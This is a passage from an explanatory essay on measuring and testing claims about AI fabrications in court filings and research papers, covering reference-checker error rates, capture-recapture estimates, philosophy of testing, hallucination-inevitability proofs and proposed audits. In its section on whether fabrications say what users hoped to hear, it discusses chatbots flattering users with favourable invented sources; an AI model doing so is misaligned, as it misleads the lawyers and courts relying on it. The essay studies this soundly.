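RefChecker missed only one bad reference but wrongly flagged half of the good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised fewer false alarms but missed 15 bad references. Judging by the last column, flags from the two tools are about equally informative. HalRef flagged good references slightly more often than bad ones (75% against 73%), so its flags did not help identify bad references in these documents. This may be because it is designed for papers in the format of one group of computing conferences.

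In this test, nearly a third of the references were bad. In published papers, about 0.3% of references are invented, according to Zhao and colleagues' estimates for arXiv and PubMed Central. The table shows what would happen if HalluCiteChecker kept the same rates (18/33 and 20/71) while bad references became rarer.

| Share of references that are bad | True flags per 10,000 references | False flags per 10,000 references | Share of flags that are correct |
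|---|---|---|---|
| 32% (the test) | 1,731 | 1,923 | 47% |
| 5% | 273 | 2,676 | 9% |
| 0.3% | 16 | 2,808 | 0.6% |

If 0.3% of references are bad, only 30 in 10,000 are bad, and the tool can wrongly flag any of the other 9,970. Someone would have to check about 170 flags by hand for each bad reference found. If a volunteer put every flagged reference on a public list of fabrications, more than 99% of the entries would be false accusations.

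RefChecker's flags would be just as unreliable (29 true and about 5,055 false), but the tool might still be useful for clearing references. Only one of the roughly 4,900 references it left unflagged would be bad. HalluCiteChecker would leave about 14 bad references among the 7,200 it didn't flag.

These numbers are uncertain because the test was tiny. With only 71 good references, HalluCiteChecker's false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 40%, and even 19% would mean 1,900 false flags per 10,000 good references. That range assumes a random sample, which this wasn't. One document supplied 26 of the 33 bad references, and if a tool misreads a PDF, it may get many of that document's references wrong at once. "Bad" also covered wrong DOIs and mismatched journals, which are much more common than invented papers.

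The choice of documents probably matters most. HalluCiteChecker looks references up in three databases, two of which specialise in computing and language research, so it would probably flag a valid reference to a paper from another field. Large audits within a single field have had far fewer false alarms. In Xu and colleagues' audit of AI and security conferences, the software flagged fewer than one valid reference in 1,000. A tool needs roughly that rate at this prevalence, because HalluCiteChecker's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.16% for half of its flags to be right. Software with so few false alarms may also miss more bad references, but Xu and colleagues' flags can't be used to measure how many.

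### Estimating the total from two searches

Capture-recapture needs no planted errors, only two separate searches of the same material. Suppose the first search finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second search found half of the errors on the first list (20 of 40). If it also found half of all errors, then its 30 finds imply a total of 60:

estimated total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

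The two searches found 50 different errors between them, so about 10 escaped both.

Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later count how many fish in a second catch have marks. Planted errors are like the marked fish, so the calculation is similar (12 × 50/20 = 30).

The method assumes that the second search is no more likely to find an error the first search found than one it missed. This is often false, because an error that is easy for one reader to find is usually easy for another. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each search has an 80% chance of finding each easy one and a 10% chance of finding each hard one.

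| | Errors | Found by each search | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| Hard | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| All | 100 | 45 | 32.5 |

On average, the two searches would find 57 or 58 different errors, and the estimated total number of errors would be 45 × 45/32.5, or about 62. A researcher would conclude that only about five errors were left, when the real number is more than 40.

The estimate is too low because the first list contains mostly easy errors. The second search finds 72% of the errors on that list, but only 45% of all errors.

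If we could tell easy errors from hard ones, we could estimate each kind separately, and both estimates would be right on average (40 × 40/32 = 50 and 5 × 5/0.5 = 50). But with so few hard errors on the lists, there is about a 60% chance that no hard error will be on both, and the formula would then require dividing by zero.

A third search might give a warning. If only five errors were left, and the third search also caught 72% of the errors, it should find three or four new ones. In fact it would find between five and six on average, but a researcher could easily attribute such a small difference to chance.

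The method can also overestimate the number of errors. Suppose the second search's two rates are swapped, so that it is good at finding hard errors and bad at finding easy ones. Each search still finds 45 errors, but only eight are on both lists, and the estimate rises to 253. This could happen if one search targeted cases that don't exist and the other involved reading real cases closely for misrepresentations.

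Only one of the two searches has to give every error the same chance of being found, and an audit can do this. Suppose the first search above is followed by a thorough check of a random 45% of the documents. On average, the audit finds 22.5 easy errors and 22.5 hard ones. The first search had already found 18 of those easy errors and 2.25 of the hard ones, so the overlap is 20.25 and the estimate is 45 × 45/20.25 = 100, which is correct.

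The audit alone would have given the same total (45/0.45). The overlap is useful because it shows how well the first search worked, finding 80% of the audit's easy errors and 10% of its hard ones. If the first search were a case record, these percentages would be the inclusion probabilities needed to correct its mix of errors.

### Three lists of British cases

At least three people or groups have compiled lists of British court cases that involve AI errors. Charlotin's worldwide database had 59 British cases in June 2026. Lee's UK list had 100 entries by the end of October. In November, The Guardian reported at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026. *Поліцейський з Англії попросив ШІ написати показання так, щоб суддя заплакав* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, says the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found them by going through published judgments.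 The technology site GSMinfo instead credits the search to The Guardian's own journalists. It also says the authorities publish no official figures.

Before comparing the lists, we would have to make them cover the same kinds of cases. The Guardian's count covers undisclosed AI use, so it includes a police officer who asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make the judge cry, which is misconduct but not necessarily fabrication. Lee includes Scottish cases and errors that may have nothing to do with AI. Matching entries would also be difficult because some of Lee's cases have anonymised titles such as *A v R*. If we missed a match, we would undercount the overlap and our estimate would be too high.

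Suppose that, after this work, Lee's list had 60 cases from England and Wales in 2026, the journalists' list had 20, and 15 were on both (these numbers are invented). The estimate would be 60 × 20/15 = 80 cases. The two lists together would have 65 different cases, so about 15 would be missing from both.

The true number would probably be higher, because the lists are unlikely to be independent. Journalists who cover this subject may well read Lee's website. If they had found five of the 15 shared cases there, we should leave those five out of their list, and the estimate would rise to 60 × 15/10 = 90. Every list is also likely to include a scathing High Court judgment, but all of them could miss a brief remark in a tribunal decision.

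Lee's tally shows how much the number of cases found depends on where people look. In February 2026, he wrote on Practice Source that it had reached 47 after he identified several more cases, all in the Employment Tribunal. By October, that tribunal accounted for 24 of his 100 entries. If neither of two lists covered the tribunal, their overlap would not indicate that those cases existed.

Lee has only five entries from the County Court, which hears most civil claims in England and Wales but publishes few of its judgments. All of these lists rely heavily on published decisions, so at best we can use their overlap to estimate how many published decisions discuss AI errors.

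Comparing the three lists can't show how many fabrications the courts failed to notice. Even a perfect match would suggest only that the lists included every relevant judgment. When a false citation fools a judge, the judgment either doesn't mention it or treats it as genuine, so none of the lists would include the case. A researcher could find some of these citations by looking up every authority cited in a random sample of published judgments. To find the ones that the judgments don't mention, the researcher would need the parties' filings.

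## Turning claims about errors into testable predictions

Readers of a case record look for patterns, and once they think they have found one, new entries tend to fit it. Karl Popper, the philosopher whose ideas Vandenbroucke used to defend case reports, distrusted this kind of support. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler immediately explained it with his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler presumably now counted this case as part of that experience.

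Adler had interpreted each earlier case in the light of his theory, so the thousand cases showed only that he could always interpret a case that way. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both men's actions by a feeling of inferiority and a need to prove that they dared to do something.

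Einstein's theory of gravity predicted that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly out of place, and Eddington led an expedition to check this during an eclipse in 1919. The prediction was risky because finding the stars in their usual places would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that confirmations of almost any theory are easy to find, and that they should count only when they come from risky predictions.

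The claim that AI systems mostly invent sources is better than Adler's theory in that we can easily describe evidence against it, such as a large number of misrepresentations. But if case records rarely include that evidence, the claim would probably pass a check against them even if it were false.

### When a confirming case counts against a claim

It seems obvious that a black crow is at least a little evidence that all crows are black. The statistician I. J. Good disagreed. Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, asks us to suppose that we live in one of two worlds:

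| | Black crows | White crows | Other birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| World 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

We pick a bird at random, and it is a black crow. The chance of this was about 0.01% in World 1 and 0.1% in World 2. The black crow therefore favors World 2, where not all crows are black, by a factor of about ten.

The same could happen with AI errors. Suppose a lawyer used one of two tools. The older one rarely makes mistakes, and all of them are invented cases. The newer one invents ten times as many cases and very occasionally misquotes a real one. If we check a random citation from the lawyer's work and find an invented case, the lawyer probably used the newer tool, so the invented case is evidence *against* the claim that all of the tool's errors are invented cases.

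The philosopher Carl Hempel (1967) replied in *The White Shoe* that he had only claimed that a black crow supports the hypothesis when we have no other information. Good had added a lot of information about the two worlds and about how we picked the bird. Hempel may be right about evidence considered in isolation, but we always know something about how the entries in a case record got there, and we should use it.

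How we pick the bird affects what we can infer from it. If we had picked at random from only the crows, a black one would have slightly favoured World 1, where the chance of black is 100% instead of 99.9%. If we had used a trap that catches only black crows, a black one would have been no evidence about colour, because the chance would have been 100% in both worlds. A case record is often more like the trap than a random pick.

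### Severe tests

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo turns Popper's idea into a more precise rule. She argues that data that agree with a claim are not evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement and had little chance of revealing flaws. She calls this "bad evidence, no test". For strong evidence, the claim must pass a severe test, one it would very probably have failed if it were false.

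One of her examples is a project at Duke University that claimed to predict which chemotherapy would work for each cancer patient. More than 100 patients signed up for the trials. A student had warned that the developers removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted their model best. When researchers at another cancer centre tested the method, keeping the data used to build the model separate from the data used to check it, its predictions were no better than chance. The editor of a case record doesn't discard awkward cases in this way, but the result can be similar if nobody notices them.

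Mayo (2004) applies the same reasoning to things we fail to find, arguing that not finding an error is a good indication that there is none only if we would very probably have detected one. If cases that break a pattern were unlikely to be recorded, their absence from the case records is weak evidence for the pattern.

Adding more cases that fit the pattern does little to confirm it. If one error in ten breaks the pattern, but such errors are a hundredth as likely as the others to be recorded, only about one entry in 900 will be an exception. We would then need some 2,700 entries for a 95% chance of seeing even one, which is more than Charlotin's whole database held in November 2026. If we drew errors at random, we would need only 29. If the exceptions had no chance of being recorded, no number of entries would be enough.

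Researchers can also easily test a claim against the wrong alternative. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) discusses the claim that 90% of swans are white. A single white swan refutes the rival claim that all swans are black, but it is almost no evidence that the figure is 90% rather than 30%. The *Varghese* case likewise refutes the claim that ChatGPT never invents court decisions, but we can't infer from it whether inventions make up 90% or 30% of ChatGPT's errors.

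### Proofs that some error is unavoidable

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems must make errors, which would show that errors occur without the need for a sample. The proofs rest on important assumptions, however, and they don't establish how often the systems people use make errors.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that gives an answer to every possible question. They assume that each question has exactly one correct answer, and count any other answer as a hallucination. Their proof uses a technique called diagonalisation. We list all the models and all the questions, then define the correct answers so that each model gets at least one wrong. Here is a small example with made-up answers:

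| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model B | No | No | Yes |
| Model C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes | No |

The correct answer to Question 1 is the opposite of Model A's, the correct answer to Question 2 is the opposite of Model B's, and so on. With infinitely many questions, we can make each model wrong infinitely often in the same way. More training doesn't help, because the list of models can include every version of every model at every stage of training.

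Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, took a statistical approach to models fresh from pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. They assumed that the text contains no errors and that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that it produces each kind of statement as often as such statements occur in real text. Their result covers only arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch, which nobody can work out from other facts.

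Suppose that 20% of the arbitrary facts in the training text appear only once. By a method that Alan Turing devised and Good published in 1953, we can estimate that about 20% of the facts in further text of the same kind would be new. A calibrated model will therefore produce statements it hasn't seen before about 20% of the time. It has no way to tell which of these are true, and there are far more false possibilities than true ones, so nearly all of them will be false. Roughly:

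hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen only once − miscalibration − small corrections

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalised this result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". They compared writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A pretrained model's error rate in writing statements must be at least about twice its error rate in judging them, again minus some corrections. Where the training data contain no pattern to learn, as with strangers' birthdays, the model can't judge validity well, so it will also write false statements.

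### What the proofs leave open

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli accept that a model could avoid hallucinating by never answering, but they argue that a useful model has to answer some new questions eventually. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models that have had no further training. They describe a simple system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated. Kalai and Vempala also warn that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable.

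Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli say that their main theorem, which they prove by diagonalisation, also doesn't apply to models that use databases or search engines. That would exclude the legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested. The proof also doesn't explain errors on questions that a model is capable of answering, such as whether *Varghese* exists, which doesn't take a hard computation to check.

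A model can also be wrong on infinitely many questions and still be wrong very rarely. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would ask one. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as we like, given enough good training data and a suitable algorithm. This doesn't show that any current model is close to that, but it means that when a chatbot invents a case, we should attribute the error to the data or the algorithm, not to the diagonalisation proof.

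The statistical results give a minimum rate, but only for one kind of fact and one kind of model. Companies train their models further after pretraining, which can reduce hallucinations but make the models less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. They propose telling the model in advance that it will lose points for a wrong answer. If it lost nine points for a wrong answer and earned one for a right answer, a model that was 60% sure should decline to answer, whereas under ordinary marking it should guess. The same model could therefore have very different error rates depending on how its developer rewarded it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) lists further causes of hallucination that arise when people use the model.

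We can learn even less from the proofs about the mix of errors, because they don't show that a model must invent references or misstate documents, two of the errors we most want to compare. Kalai and Vempala think that most publications are mentioned more than once in the training text, so they see no statistical reason why a model must invent references. They suggest that invented references may have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity. They also see no clear statistical reason why a model must misstate a document the user has given it, since it could check its answer against the document.

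### A procedure for testing a claim

We therefore need new evidence, and we should decide in advance what would count against the claim. Anyone who wants to test a pattern from a case record can do so in six steps:

1. Name the population. "AI" is too vague, but "briefs that lawyers filed in US federal courts in 2026" is a population that someone could sample.
2. Choose a sampling method. An item's chance of being picked must not depend on whether anyone suspects an error in it.
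3. Define an error and the unit for counting it, and decide how to handle doubtful cases.
4. Predict a result, preferably as a number.
5. State what result would count against the claim. Some results may be too close to call, and it is best to say beforehand which ones.
6. Work out what we would see if the pattern in the record came purely from detection. If the claim and the detection explanation predict the same result, we need a different test.

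The last step is the easiest to forget. A prediction that next year's court decisions will again involve mostly small firms may well come true, but it would come true under either explanation.

Audits have already tested one such pattern, suggested by notorious cases, that a few heavily contaminated papers contain most of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues' data refuted this for PubMed Central.

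### How many items to check

If a random sample of 200 errors contains about half of one type, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.07

Halving the margin would take four times as many errors. The difference between two samples of 200, such as errors from two different years, has a margin of about 10 points.

The 200 are errors, so if 1% of citations are false, someone has to check about 20,000 citations to find them. The formula assumes that the errors are independent, but errors in the same brief tend to be alike. If the 200 came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between the types of error in each group, they would provide about as much information as 67 independent errors (200 divided by 1 + 4 × 0.5), and the margin of error would grow to 12 points.

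A different calculation applies when the checkers find no errors. If 1% of a tool's answers contained an error, the chance of getting 300 clean answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 clean answers, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean answers approximates this upper limit, so 3,000 clean answers would put the rate below about 0.1%.

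The 1% limit assumes that answers marked clean really contain no errors. If the checkers catch only 80% of errors, 300 apparently clean answers put the limit on the error rate at about 1.25% (1%/0.8). These limits also apply only to the kind of question sampled, so 300 clean answers about famous cases would be little evidence about the error rate for obscure ones.

### Why to register the prediction first

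Once we know a result, we easily believe that we expected it all along. In *The preregistration revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) distinguish predicting new observations from "postdiction", forming a hypothesis from observations we already have. Both are useful, but mistaking postdiction for prediction makes findings less credible. Their remedy is to write down the research questions and analysis plan before seeing the outcomes, as Magesh and colleagues did with their legal questions.

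Suppose a researcher audits briefs and makes ten independent comparisons of error rates, by firm size, area of law, state and so on. Even if none of these factors affects error rates, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one comparison will be significant at the usual 5% level. If the researcher reports only that one, readers will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

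Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, distinguishes two kinds of preregistration. Registering a prediction, such as "small firms will have the higher rate", shows that the hypothesis came before the data. Registering an analysis plan limits the researcher's freedom to choose a favourable method later. A claim about AI errors needs both, because someone who registered only a correct prediction about which firms would do worse could still decide afterwards whether a wrong page number counts as an error.

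Statisticians disagree about how much it matters when a hypothesis was proposed. Some Bayesians compare hypotheses by the ratio of the data's probabilities under each, which is the same whenever the researcher thought of them. Mayo objects that someone who searches long enough will probably find a hypothesis that fits well, even if it is false. But the two sides should agree about case records. If exceptions can't enter a record, then a record without exceptions is equally probable whether or not exceptions exist. A Bayesian would conclude that such a record isn't evidence either way, and Mayo would say that it doesn't test whether exceptions exist.

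Registering a prediction doesn't correct a biased sample, however. If a researcher registered a prediction about the next 500 entries in Charlotin's database and analysed them exactly as promised, the sample would still depend on which errors had been detected.

### Claim 1: most fabrications are invented sources

The share of invented citations depends heavily on what counts as an error. In LawDistrict's count of errors in court cases, that share rises from 53% to 73% if we leave out misrepresentations because they cite something real. A test that counted only inventions and false quotations could confirm the claim without addressing the main rival explanation, so we should count misrepresentations too.

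The population could be unedited drafts by one named version of a chatbot. Researchers could take 500 legal questions from randomly chosen briefs that lawyers filed before ChatGPT existed, and ask the chatbot to draft an argument on each. If each draft had ten citations and 4% of all the citations were false, the drafts would contain about 200 false citations. The researchers would have to check that each cited case exists, that any quotation is accurate and that the case supports the claim.

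The claim predicts that more than half of the 200 errors will be invented citations. If the errors are independent, 114 or more would support the claim at 95% confidence, 86 or fewer would count against it, and anything in between would be inconclusive.

If invented cases dominate the court record only because they are easy to catch, their share should fall well below half when every citation gets the same thorough check. Earlier, the two sets of assumed detection ratios applied to LawDistrict's figures gave true shares of 14% and 33%, or about 28 and 66 of the 200.

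If lawyers tend to remove invented cases before filing, these cases will be more common in drafts than in filings. A second audit, of randomly sampled filings, would measure the difference.

The claim may well fail for tools that search a legal database, since none of the 20 errors that Magesh and colleagues published was an invented case. It may still hold for chatbots that answer from memory.

### Claim 2: small law firms produce more of them

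About 90% of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample of court cases had 25 lawyers or fewer. To find out whether small firms have a higher error rate, we could randomly draw equal numbers of briefs that small and larger firms filed in US federal courts in 2026. Checkers should count the briefs that cite at least one case that doesn't exist, without knowing which firm wrote each one.

The claim needs a number, so suppose small firms' briefs are affected at least twice as often as large firms'. If error rates differ this much, the audit should show a clear gap between firm sizes. If only detection differs, the audit should show little or no gap, because it checks every firm's citations the same way.

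This test needs a much larger sample than the previous one, because most briefs will have no invented cases. If 2% of small firms' briefs and 1% of larger firms' briefs contain invented cases, we would need about 2,300 briefs from each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With only 200 from each, we would expect four such briefs from small firms and two from larger firms, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

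If the rate is instead 1.5% in both groups, we would expect about 35 affected briefs in each, and the 95% range for the ratio between the groups would run from about 0.6 to 1.6. That would count against the claim of a twofold difference.

Small firms may well both make errors more often and be more likely to have them recorded. If they had 2.25 times as many *recorded* cases per brief, and the audit found that their briefs contained errors 1.5 times as often, their errors would also have to be 1.5 times as likely to be recorded (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25).

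A clear gap between small and large firms could have causes other than small firms being more careless with AI. Small firms might use AI more often, which an anonymous survey could help test. Or larger firms might have more staff to check drafts, which an audit of drafts could help test. The researchers should also check some briefs from before ChatGPT, in case small firms have always made more citation mistakes.

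### Claim 3: fabrications tend to say what the user hoped to hear

Lawyers cite cases that help their clients, so they have no reason to put an invented case in a brief if it helps the other side. The invented cases in court filings would therefore mostly favour the people who filed them, even if chatbots had no tendency to invent cases that help their users. That tendency sounds plausible, but the many apparent examples in filings don't establish it.

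Researchers could avoid this problem with a direct test. They would write a set of legal questions and ask an AI model each one twice, for example once as the landlord's lawyer and once as the tenant's. The prompt would ask for a balanced account of the law, because a one-sided answer would be unsurprising if it asked for cases that help the client. People who had not seen the prompts would then judge which side each fabricated source favours, and put sources that favour neither in a separate category.

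If the chatbot ignores who is asking, about half of the remaining fabrications will favour the user. This holds even if it tends to invent cases that favour landlords, because landlords' and tenants' lawyers ask the same questions equally often. We could take the claim that fabrications "tend to" favour the user to mean that at least 60% do. With 200 independent fabrications, 114 or more in the user's favour would show some tendency to favour the user, while 106 or fewer would count against a tendency as strong as 60%.

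If selection alone explains the pattern, the raw answers should split evenly, and the split should become lopsided only after users decide what to keep. Researchers could also test this selection step by asking lawyers which of the sources they would put in a brief.

Judging the genuine sources in the same answers would also be useful. If 65% of both the fabricated and the genuine sources favour the user, the chatbot tends to please, but its fabrications favour the user no more often than its genuine sources do.

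Without a definition fixed in advance, the claim that chatbots invent what the user hoped to hear could easily become as untestable as Adler's theory. If a chatbot invented a case that hurt the user's side, somebody could always say that the user had secretly hoped for a warning. For the test, "what the user hoped to hear" has to mean something that favours the side named in the prompt.

### Rewording "AI fabrications are X"

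Most general statements about AI fabrications combine a description of known cases with a guess about unknown ones. It is better to write these as two sentences. For example, "AI fabrications are mostly invented cases" could become:

LawDistrict classed 53% of the 3,609 AI errors it counted in court cases as invented citations. We predict that more than half of 200 randomly chosen errors in this chatbot's unedited drafts will also be invented citations. A count of 86 or fewer would be evidence against the prediction.

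The first sentence will remain true whatever an audit finds. The second could turn out to be false, but readers will know what it means and how to check it.

The same approach works for claims about change, such as Chief Judge Elrod's remark that fabrications now often involve misquoting or misstating real cases. We could report what her court found in the *Fletcher* brief and then predict that invented cases will make up a smaller share of errors in a random sample of filings from 2026 than in one from 2024. With 200 errors from each year, the audit could reliably detect a fall of about 15 percentage points, but it would often miss a fall of five.
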